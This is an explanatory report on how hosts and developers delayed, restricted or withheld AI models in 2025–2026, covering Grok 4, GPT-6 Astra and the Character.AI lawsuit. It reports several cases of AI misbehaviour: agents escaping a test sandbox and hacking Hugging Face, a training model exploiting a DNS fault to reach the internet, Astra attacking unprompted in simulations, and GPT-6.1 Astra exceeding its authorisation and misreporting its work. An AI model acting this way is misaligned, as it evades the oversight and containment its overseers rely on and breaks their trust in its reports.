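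## Microsoft's delay in offering xAI's Grok 4, 2025

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in 2023 although OpenAI had reportedly advised it to wait, but it delayed offering xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's company, released the model on 9 July, and Microsoft opened it to all customers of Azure AI Foundry, the catalogue of models in its cloud, 82 days later, on 29 September. Microsoft's pages confirm both dates and describe the safeguards it added. The account of its tests during July comes only from The Verge, which relied on unnamed sources.

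### Grok's posts and the release of Grok 4

Microsoft had been quick to offer xAI's previous model, Grok 3. It opened a free two-week preview on 19 May, according to *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025). *Microsoft is now hosting xAI's Grok 3 models* reports that Microsoft hosted the models and billed customers itself.

xAI also runs a chatbot called Grok on Musk's social network, X. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI instructed it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* On 8 July the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The next day xAI said it was removing "inappropriate" posts, Burke (2025) reports in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*.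 It released Grok 4 the same day.

xAI and its owner gave different explanations. In an apology late on 11 July, xAI blamed an update that had made the chatbot susceptible to extremist posts by X users. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix the chatbot's behaviour through its standing instructions, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces his post.

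Azure customers would receive the model without X's code or instructions, so they had little to fear from this particular fault if xAI's explanation was right. If Musk's was right, the same behaviour could appear in their own products. But the chatbot was presumably running on an earlier model on 8 July, so Microsoft could not tell from either explanation how Grok 4 would behave and needed to test the new model itself.

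### The tests and the restricted preview

Microsoft's red teams spent July testing Grok 4, according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025), published in the Verge on 7 August. Warren's sources said the chatbot's praise of Hitler had alarmed people at Microsoft, which was then getting ready to offer the new model. One source called some of the red teams' early reports "very ugly". Microsoft then began work on a private preview for a handful of customers. It would not give Warren a statement he could attribute to a named spokesperson.

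Nobody has published the red teams' reports, so "very ugly" could refer to antisemitism, sexual content or how easily the testers got round the model's refusals. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* also mentions a private preview, but that detail may come from The Verge.

In its catalogue entry *Grok 4* (2025), Microsoft says it found the model "less aligned" than the others it had evaluated and offered through Azure Direct, the part of the catalogue it sells itself. Grok 4 scored lower on safety tests and on tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. These results make the reported red-team findings more believable, but the entry does not confirm when Microsoft ran the tests or why it delayed the launch.

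### The general offer on Azure

Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* (2025) announced the launch on 29 September. Microsoft said it had worked closely with xAI "over the last month" to improve the model's responsible design, and had put Grok 4 through safety tests and compliance checks. That month would have started in late August, so the announcement leaves most of the delay unexplained. It also does not say whether xAI changed the model's weights.

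Microsoft switched on its content filter, Azure AI Content Safety, by default and included it in the price. It told customers that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model" and promised to keep strengthening it. The catalogue entry warned that Grok 4 might produce explicit content more readily than other models and that the filter might not cover every kind of harm. Customers were to write safety instructions and run their own evaluations before using Grok 4 in a live product.

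Microsoft therefore released Grok 4 while still rating it less safe than comparable models. It may have judged that the filter and customers' own precautions made up for the difference, or that customers could accept some extra risk once they knew about it. Microsoft did not label the model "generally available" until 27 February 2026, when *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) described it as ready for production use.

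### What a host can do after the developer's release

A developer can also test, filter and restrict its own model. But a host can do so after the developer has declared the model ready, and it can apply a stricter standard for its own customers.

A commercial partner can also compare a model with its competitors. Microsoft had run safety tests on models from several companies, and it published Grok 4's results in its catalogue, where customers could compare them with other models' results. xAI would have had little reason to tell buyers that its model was less aligned than competitors' models. Microsoft had less to lose by saying so, because a customer who took the warning seriously could choose another model from the same catalogue.

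A private preview lets a host choose customers who can supervise the model properly and report faults. A bank testing Grok 4 on internal documents exposes far fewer people to a bad answer than a company that puts it into a public chatbot. Some of the chosen customers should still have demanding uses for the model, or the host will learn little about how it behaves in them.

Default filters protect customers who never think about safety settings, but other customers may be able to turn them off. Microsoft went further with a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Fast. Moneypenny's announcement says that Microsoft's evaluations again pointed to increased risks, and that the company added a safety prompt customers cannot disable. A determined user may still find a way round the prompt, though Microsoft says it expects customers not to try.

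A host's most powerful tool is to leave a model out of its catalogue, but customers may still be able to get the model elsewhere. xAI sold access to its models directly, and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub let some users of its coding assistant, Copilot, connect to xAI with their own keys. Microsoft's delay therefore mainly affected businesses that preferred to buy through Azure. Warren notes that xAI wanted access to those businesses, which gave Microsoft some leverage to ask for improvements, though it is not known whether Microsoft used it.

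### Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft had a published policy for dangerous models when Grok 4 came out, but it covered other dangers. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) tracks three capabilities: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping with serious cyberattacks; and doing expert-level work autonomously.

Microsoft first screens a model with tests of general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. If the model has frontier capabilities, Microsoft then assesses it in more depth and rates the risk from each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical. It must reduce any high or critical risk to medium or low before deployment. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it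 cannot sufficiently reduce.

The 2025 text is unclear on whether this applies to a model that Microsoft only hosts. It mostly refers to "Microsoft's most advanced AI models", which suggests models of its own. But the screening also covers "any model" whose initial training took more than 10^26 FLOPs (floating-point operations, a measure of computation). On a broad reading, that would include a large enough xAI model.

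Even on that reading, the pause clause would not have applied to antisemitic answers. The framework leaves risks that depend heavily on culture and context to Microsoft's broader AI governance programme. That programme covers models the company deploys as well as those it develops, so it probably required Microsoft's staff to evaluate Grok 4. According to the framework, the programme aims to bring overall risk to "an appropriate level", which leaves Microsoft to decide how long to wait.

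Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is more explicit about other companies' models. Microsoft now screens a third-party model if it fine-tunes that model using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If Microsoft does not know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOPs, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Hosting an unchanged model does not meet this test. The new version also requires screening for any model in scope of certain frontier AI laws, without expressly limiting this to Microsoft's own models. However, it also says the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft".

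The 2026 version adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the tracked capabilities. Microsoft defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs at scale. A model that produced extremist propaganda might qualify, but a chatbot that only insults people would not. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for this risk.

Neither version obliged Microsoft to hold back Grok 4. The framework grew out of voluntary commitments, and Microsoft can revise it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes changes to the broader programme, including stronger reviews before release. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* that the reworked Responsible AI Standard now covers models, platform services and applications separately. This could make a host's duties clearer, though the change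 came a year too late to affect how Microsoft handled Grok 4.

### Organisations that moved faster

The US Department of Defense showed less public hesitation than Microsoft. Mathews (2025) reports in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* that xAI announced a contract with the department worth up to $200 million on 14 July, six days after the chatbot's posts. But officials may have negotiated most of the contract before the posts, and signing it did not mean that staff began using Grok that week.

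The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for US federal agencies, was less consistent. Futurism, citing Wired, reports that GSA leaders were still asking staff about progress on Grok the week after the posts. One employee described the staff's reaction as "Do you not read a newspaper?" Shortly before the GSA was to announce a deal, staff were told to remove Grok from the offer, for reasons that remain unclear. On 25 September, four days before Microsoft's launch, the GSA announced an agreement giving agencies access to Grok 4 for $0.42 per organisation (GSA, 2025).

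Parts of Microsoft were also moving faster. GitHub's *Grok Code Fast 1 is rolling out in public preview* (2025) announced that another xAI model was available to paying Copilot users from 26 August, though in organisations an administrator had to enable it first. Techzine, citing The Register, reports that Eric Bailey, a senior designer at GitHub, publicly complained that the company had pushed the model through with a superficial security check and against an engineering team's wishes. GitHub said the model had passed a full review under Microsoft's standards that included automated and manual tests. Bailey may not have seen the full review in his job, but he criticised his employer under his own name, which people rarely do lightly.

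### Rules, publicity or other models to sell

Microsoft's treatment of other xAI models helps narrow down why it held back Grok 4. Microsoft opened two related models to Azure customers shortly before it offered Grok 4 (Moneypenny, 2025, *Announcing the Grok 4 Fast Models from xAI*). A year later, it added Grok 4.6 to GitHub Copilot two days after the model's release, according to Enterprise DNA, a business site that cites GitHub's changelog.

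| xAI model | Microsoft service | Opened to customers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Azure | 19 May 2025 | Microsoft |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | GitHub Copilot | 26 August 2025 | GitHub |
| Grok 4 Fast | Azure | 25 September 2025 | Moneypenny |
| Grok 4 | Azure | 29 September 2025 | Microsoft |
| Grok 4.6 | GitHub Copilot | 2026, two days after release | Enterprise DNA |

Microsoft had promoted Grok 3 at its conference in May, so it clearly had no general objection to xAI and seems unlikely to have held back Grok 4 simply to protect OpenAI.

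Waiting cost Microsoft little because it had other models to sell. Suppose, with invented figures, that Azure customers would spend $10m a month on Grok 4. If 90% of that money goes to other Azure models while Grok 4 is unavailable, Microsoft loses only $1m a month in sales. xAI loses its share of the full $10m, except where customers come to it directly. Microsoft had no such alternative with Bing Chat, whose launch it saw as a race against Google. But the low cost explains only why Microsoft could afford to delay Grok 4, not why it chose to, since the same was true of Grok 3, which it did not hold back.

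The timing and Warren's sources both suggest that bad publicity caused the delay. Grok was in the news again in early August for generating nude images of Taylor Swift, while Microsoft was preparing the private preview. But such scandals are also evidence about a model's risks. Even a host unconcerned about its reputation would have had good reason to test xAI's next model more thoroughly after 8 July, and bad test results would then have prolonged the delay under almost any sensible internal rule.

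Most likely, the posts prompted closer testing, the results prolonged it, and Microsoft could wait because it had other models to offer. Internal records could test this explanation. If Microsoft had already scheduled a month of red teaming before 8 July, the delay was due more to routine rules than to the scandal. Test scores that improved between July and September would suggest that Microsoft was waiting for a safer product, while flat scores would suggest that it was waiting for the news to fade. If Grok 3 did as badly as Grok 4 on the same tests and Microsoft released it anyway, the scandal is probably why Microsoft treated Grok 4 differently.

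## Models that OpenAI restricted or withheld in 2026 while partners held licences

In September 2026 OpenAI restricted one model and withheld another while Microsoft held a licence to its models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from 3 September and limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The developer was the cautious party in these cases, whereas with Grok 4 it was Microsoft, which delayed the model after xAI had released it.

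No partner, including Microsoft, is known to have asked for either model sooner, so these were not disputes. The two cases show that OpenAI can hold back a model when its partners accept the decision. Whether it could do so against Microsoft's wishes depends partly on contract terms that the two companies have not announced.

### What Microsoft's licence covers

In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) described its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) as "inclusive of model and infrastructure" and said it could use the IP in products like its Copilot assistant. That contract ran through 2030. The companies announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft then owned about 27% of the corporation.

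Under the new terms, as OpenAI (2025) summarised them, Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032 and include "models post-AGI, with appropriate safety guardrails". The rights were exclusive until AGI, and an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement on 27 April 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but "will now be non-exclusive". OpenAI can serve all its products on any cloud, though Azure gets them first "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities".

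| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive to Microsoft | Until AGI | No |
| Choice of cloud | API on Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, but Azure first |
| Wording on safety | "Appropriate safety guardrails" for models after AGI | None |
| Rights to OpenAI's research | Until 2030 or verified AGI, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
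| Who approves a release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The phrase about guardrails is the only safety condition in either summary, and it may not cover GPT-6 Astra, because it concerns models built after AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued at Astra's launch that AGI had effectively arrived, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*, but the panel had not verified that claim. The companies did not explain who decides which guardrails are appropriate. If OpenAI does, it can attach conditions to Microsoft's use of a model, but if Microsoft does, the phrase is little more than a promise to be careful. The guardrails may still apply after April 2026, since the companies were amending an existing agreement and may have left that part unchanged.

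Under the October terms, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's research, which the companies defined as its confidential methods, including "models intended for internal deployment or research only". Microsoft therefore had some rights even in models that OpenAI never planned to sell. But a right to use IP need not include a right to offer a model to the public. The companies did not explain what Microsoft could do with an internal model or whether OpenAI had to provide one.

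OpenAI's promise to ship first on Azure covers the order in which clouds receive a product. It sets no deadline for releasing a model, so OpenAI can withhold one entirely without breaking the promise.

Read literally, the exception to that promise applies only if Microsoft both cannot support a product and chooses not to. If Microsoft could support the product but declined, OpenAI might have to wait before offering it on another cloud, which would let Microsoft delay OpenAI. The full contract probably contains deadlines or definitions that prevent an indefinite wait, but the companies have not announced any. They also have not said when OpenAI must deliver a new checkpoint, whether Microsoft may launch one before OpenAI does, or what happens if they disagree about its safety.

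### OpenAI's internal brakes

Inside OpenAI, the first formal check is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

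The SAG reads two reports on each such model, one assessing whether the model has crossed a threshold and the other describing the safeguards and the evidence that they work. It then judges the remaining risk and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. The leadership can reject this advice, so the SAG can make a release harder to defend but cannot stop one that the chief executive is determined to make. When the SAG was first set up, OpenAI's chief executive appointed its members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.

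The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, oversees the leadership's decisions. According to OpenAI's 2025 undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee can halt a release, so it can stop a model that the SAG and the leadership have both approved.

The committee's power to halt a release could also help OpenAI resist a partner. If Microsoft pressed Altman for a model, he could reply that the decision belonged to a committee he does not sit on. An integrator can offer a chief executive a higher access fee or a larger computing contract, but those matter less to directors whose job is to judge safety. But the committee needs accurate information to use its power, and OpenAI's directors reportedly did not always get accurate information about GPT-4.

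OpenAI gave the undertakings, so they do not bind Microsoft. The committee can order OpenAI not to release or deliver a model, but it cannot order Microsoft to stop using a copy it already has.

Control over a model's release also does not prevent harm that the model causes beforehand. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that runs a repository of AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. His office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes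 After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### A review before each stage

OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The 2025 version may therefore no longer describe OpenAI's practice. In a 28 September post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

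A fuller description came on 18 November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI divides a model's path into three stages and requires a safety review before the model advances to the next:

- In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, with no live internet access. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet be confident that the model will behave as intended. Teams of its strongest models try to break out, so that OpenAI can find gaps in the isolation.
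- In internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use the model for practical work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post, reports that they can connect it to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. Isolation then offers less protection, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour, controls on the surrounding system and real-time monitoring.
- In external deployment, people and organisations outside OpenAI receive the model.

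At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach. These judgements "may be reviewed" with the SAG, and the SSC may oversee them. The word "may" suggests that staff make some decisions without either body.

Isolation can fail, so OpenAI does not rely on it alone. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration fault in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and gained limited access to the internet. According to IT之家, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system, Control Room, that can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction.

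A partner preparing a launch does not clearly belong to any of the three stages. Its engineers are not OpenAI employees, so their work is not internal deployment as OpenAI defines it, but the model has not yet reached the public. This gap matters more for a model above the Critical threshold, which needs safeguards before release wherever it runs. OpenAI can cut off a workload on its own systems in seconds, but it probably needs Microsoft's help to stop a copy running on Microsoft's servers.

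### GPT-6 Astra's staged release

GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which the Free Press Journal describes as the ability to find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The newspaper reports that Astra scored 100% on one hacking benchmark, against 5.5% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI delayed Astra by several weeks while it rebuilt its safety tools, even though it was other models that had attacked Hugging Face.

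On 3 September OpenAI opened Astra to enterprise customers with access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity platform. *GPT-6 Astra* (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026) announced that Microsoft was offering the model to selected Azure customers from the same day, through a limited access programme. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Heads For Weekly Drop* quotes Satya Nadella as "excited to see early customers already using Astra on Azure". Microsoft must therefore have prepared its service before the launch, either with a copy of the model or through a connection to OpenAI's servers.

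Other Azure customers had to wait. In *GPT-6 Astra in Microsoft Foundry*, Nopanen (2026) describes looking for the model in an ordinary account the next day and not finding it. Newsbricks' *GPT-6 Astra Delayed as Jensen Huang Declares AGI Has arrived* reports that developers using OpenAI's API, Azure and Amazon's AWS Bedrock service were still waiting in the days after launch. Newsbricks is a little-known site, so its account of AWS is weak evidence. If that account is correct, the promise to ship first on Azure gave some of Microsoft's customers early access but did not exempt Microsoft from the staged release.

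OpenAI's own customers also had to wait for Astra. Subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive consumer plan, usually get new models on launch day, and many complained when they could not find it. Altman apologised, and all paying subscribers later gained access. Azure customers got access before Pro subscribers, which OpenAI probably would not have allowed if it were using safety as a pretext to favour its own products. But some of the delay may have been unrelated to safety, since the reports do not separate planned checks from ordinary launch problems.

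By 22 September, Microsoft was promoting Astra to customers for AI agents in live use (Moneypenny, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry*). OpenAI still limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted security defenders. It is not known whether Microsoft belonged to that group, or whether its engineers could use the functions that its customers could not. On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a separate product for cybersecurity work, which it lists on its *Safety* page.

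How OpenAI restricts a function affects whether a licensed partner can lift the restriction. A refusal trained into the model comes with it wherever it runs. If OpenAI uses a filter and Microsoft hosts the model itself, OpenAI depends on Microsoft to keep the filter on. But a filter is easier to adjust for a trusted customer, so it is the more practical way to give defenders functions that everyone else lacks.

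The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published results for Astra on 28 September. According to Vanguard, Astra carried out cyberattacks on its own initiative in the institute's simulations significantly more often than two earlier OpenAI models. By then, customers had been using Astra for more than three weeks. A host could have restricted Astra on its own servers without asking OpenAI, as Microsoft had restricted Grok 4, but there is no known report that any did.

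### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on the same day that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also criticised how the model reported its work to users.

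Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". Suppose a user asks an agent to update a spreadsheet that turns out to be password-protected. A lazy agent gives up at once, while an agent that exceeds its authority searches the user's email for the password and opens the file. A good agent asks the user what to do. Training that rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks discourages giving up but can encourage the model to exceed its authority. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI may have reduced laziness partly at the expense of keeping the model within scope.

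The Wall Street Journal first reported OpenAI's decision to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra before launch. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian article based on Reuters, repeats the Journal's finding that the model behaved deceptively more often than the previous version. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI had intended to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

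An integrator would find the inaccurate reports the harder of the two faults to handle. It can limit what an agent does by withholding passwords, blocking websites or requiring a person to approve each payment. But it often checks the agent's work by reading the agent's own report. If that report is unreliable, the integrator needs separate records of every file the agent opened and every command it ran, and someone has to read them. An integrator with good records might reasonably have called its product ready even though OpenAI was right to call the model unready for general use.

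The episode does not show the SSC using its power. Jain presented the decision as OpenAI's, and the news reports do not mention the committee or the SAG. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, which the 2025 framework's thresholds do not cover, since they concern how much harm a model could do. The UK results suggest that the model already on sale also had some trouble with scope. OpenAI may have found that the new version was worse on scope, as the Journal's report implies it was on honesty, or it may have raised its standard after the summer's incidents.

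Holding the model back hurt OpenAI less than it would have in a normal year. GPT-6 Astra was 25 days old, so customers still had a new and powerful model. Nobody outside OpenAI relied on the withheld successor yet, and OpenAI had no service to withdraw.

Microsoft and AWS are not known to have offered GPT-6.1 Astra to anyone. OpenAI gave no new date for it, and ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Microsoft's customers received a later version instead. Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) announced on 20 November that GPT-6.2 Astra was rolling out in Copilot, 53 days after OpenAI confirmed that it would withhold GPT-6.1.

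### If Microsoft had wanted it sooner

There are no reports that Microsoft objected, but this is weak evidence that it was content to wait. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, which gives it good reasons to complain in private. When OpenAI advised delaying Bing Chat, the press reported it only about four months after the 2023 launch.

To use GPT-6.1 Astra, Microsoft would have needed access to the model as well as permission. IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* (2026) reports that since July 2026 Microsoft has run some OpenAI models on its own systems and reached others through OpenAI's API. OpenAI can withhold a model by not enabling it in the API. But if OpenAI had already delivered the weights so that Microsoft could prepare a launch, only the contract would have prevented Microsoft from using the model.

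OpenAI therefore protects itself best by finishing its review before it delivers the weights. This conflicts somewhat with the promise to ship first on Azure, because Microsoft needs time to install and test a large model before launch day. OpenAI could let Microsoft test a candidate model through the API and deliver the weights only after the final review. Microsoft's engineers would then have less time to prepare, and Azure's launch might come a few days later.

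OpenAI and Microsoft both have more alternatives than they had in 2023. OpenAI can sell through other clouds, so it depends less on Microsoft, and Microsoft can put competitors' models into its products. According to IDM, Microsoft made Anthropic's Claude the default in Excel and PowerPoint in May 2026, then named OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the preferred model across its main office applications in July.

These alternatives reduce the risk that Microsoft will launch an OpenAI model against OpenAI's advice, but they put a different kind of pressure on OpenAI. "Every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill," Microsoft's Jared Spataro told Fortune in March, in a remark that IDM quotes. If he is right, a developer that spends two more months on safety can expect a competitor to overtake it in that time. Microsoft could switch its customers to Claude without demanding GPT-6.1 Astra or breaking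 an agreement, and OpenAI would lose sales because of its caution. The wait for GPT-6.2 was 53 days, just short of the 60 that Spataro described.

The US government may also help decide when a model is released. IDM reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached GitHub Copilot on 9 July, its launch day, after the Trump administration had approved a broad release. The release apparently needed that approval as well as agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft.

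### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public and offered it only to organisations it had approved, ITPro reports. OpenAI, by contrast, sold Astra widely but withheld certain functions.

A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records can use OpenAI's Astra, because the work does not involve hacking. It can use Anthropic's Mythos only if Anthropic approves the hospital, however harmless its plans. However, a criminal can also sign up for Astra and try to get round the restriction on its cyber functions, but would need Anthropic's approval before trying anything with Mythos.

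The difference can be large, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer has 100,000 possible customers, one in 10,000 of them plans an attack, and the developer's restrictions on dangerous functions stop 90% of attempts. If it sells to everyone, ten customers try and one succeeds. If it gives an unrestricted model to 200 organisations picked at random, the expected number of attackers among them is 0.02. Limiting access this way is 50 times safer, even without vetting, but 99,800 customers go without the model. If the restrictions stopped 99.9% of attempts, selling to everyone would be safer, with an average of 0.01 successful attacks.

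A developer that is unsure how well its restrictions work therefore has a good reason to start by limiting access to a list of approved organisations. The calculation leaves out attackers who steal an approved organisation's password, and it treats every attack as equally harmful. An attacker inside a large approved company could do more damage than one with a stolen credit card and a consumer account.

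Cloud hosts complicate a developer's list of approved customers because the host checks who each customer is and opens or closes the connection to the model. On AWS, Anthropic cannot see customers' prompts, so it would have to rely on Amazon to notice if an approved organisation shared its access with someone else. A host can still enforce a list more easily than a ban on certain uses, because it only has to compare an account with the approved names rather than work out whether a customer who asks about a security flaw intends to repair it or exploit it.

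## Lawsuits that name the other company: Google over Character.AI, Microsoft over ChatGPT

If a customer on Anthropic's approved list used Mythos to hurt someone, the victim could sue the customer, Anthropic and perhaps the cloud company that hosted the model. Two US lawsuits over chatbots test how far responsibility extends along such a chain. In one, a mother sued Google over an app that another company, Character Technologies, built and ran. In the other, the estate of a murdered woman is suing both Microsoft and OpenAI over OpenAI's ChatGPT.

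Both rely largely on product liability law, which makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must prove that a defect caused the harm but, unlike in a negligence claim, need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

### Google's part in Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide linked to Character.AI*. Garcia alleged that the app lacked protections for children and that its chatbots insisted they were real people.

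Character Technologies was both developer and integrator, since it supplied the model and the app. Garcia's case against Google depended mainly on the technology's origins. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her account. Shazeer and De Freitas developed the chatbot model LaMDA at Google and in 2021 asked to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. Google began supplying the start-up with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024 the companies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the start-up's model and rehired its founders.

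On this account, Google judged a model unready, and the people who had made it then released something similar through a new company. Garcia alleged that they set up the company to get round Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand. The licence came about five months after her son's death, so it cannot have affected the chatbots he used, but it may show how close the two companies were.

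### The ruling of May 2025

Google moved to dismiss the case. In ruling on such a motion, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they plausibly support a legal claim. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims proceed. She rejected only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

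Garcia called Google a component manufacturer, a company that makes a part of someone else's product. Under the Florida law that Conway applied, such a company can be liable if the part itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the company "substantially participates" in integrating the part into the product's design and that integration creates the defect that causes the harm.

Google answered that Character.AI contained none of Google's proprietary parts and that Google had not substantially participated in any integration. Conway accepted that Google would not be a component manufacturer if the start-up had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google". She made the second allegation "on information and belief",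 meaning that she believed it but did not know it first-hand.

On integration, Conway relied on Google's cloud services and specialised chips. Garcia alleged that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without them. Conway contrasted this with an earlier case in which the court found that designing car seats together with the carmaker was not substantial participation. The distinction is hard to apply, since a seat designed for a particular car seems more closely tied to the finished product than rented computing power is. Conway called Google's alleged involvement "considerable" but did not explain how much involvement would have been too little.

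Garcia's lawyer told Law360 it was "historic" that Google could be liable for supplying the app's digital infrastructure. That description goes further than the order, which also relied on the models and intellectual property that Google had allegedly contributed. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the "complex history" between the two companies. Few cloud suppliers have such a history with their customers, and the ruling does not settle whether a company that only rents out computers counts as a component manufacturer.

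Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which means giving substantial help to someone else's wrongdoing while actually knowing of it. Carelessly failing to find out is not enough. Conway found Garcia's allegations sufficient because Google's employees had studied LaMDA's dangers, including the risk that users would read too much into a chatbot's words. Google had also allegedly tailored its computing services to the start-up's needs, unlike a service open to everyone.

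The argument is weakest where it moves from LaMDA to Character.AI. Google could have known exactly what was wrong with its own model in 2021 without knowing what a separate company was offering teenagers in 2023. At trial, Garcia would have needed evidence that the two models had the same faults and that Google knew it.

For the negligence claims, Conway asked whether the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were "in a position to control". She found that they had done so by releasing the app, but did not separately discuss whether Google could have controlled that risk. She also treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's complaint was about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations.

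### An untested claim and a settlement

The ruling gave Garcia the chance to prove her case. Because Conway had to assume facts that Google disputes, it did not establish that the app contained anything made by Google, that the app was defective or that it caused her son's death. A Google spokesperson said that the two companies were separate and that Google was not involved in making or running the app "or any component part of it", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

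The ruling also has limited force as precedent. It came from a federal trial judge applying Florida law, so it does not bind the California court hearing the case against Microsoft. As FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, a defendant has no automatic right to appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, so Google could not simply ask a higher court to review the ruling at once.

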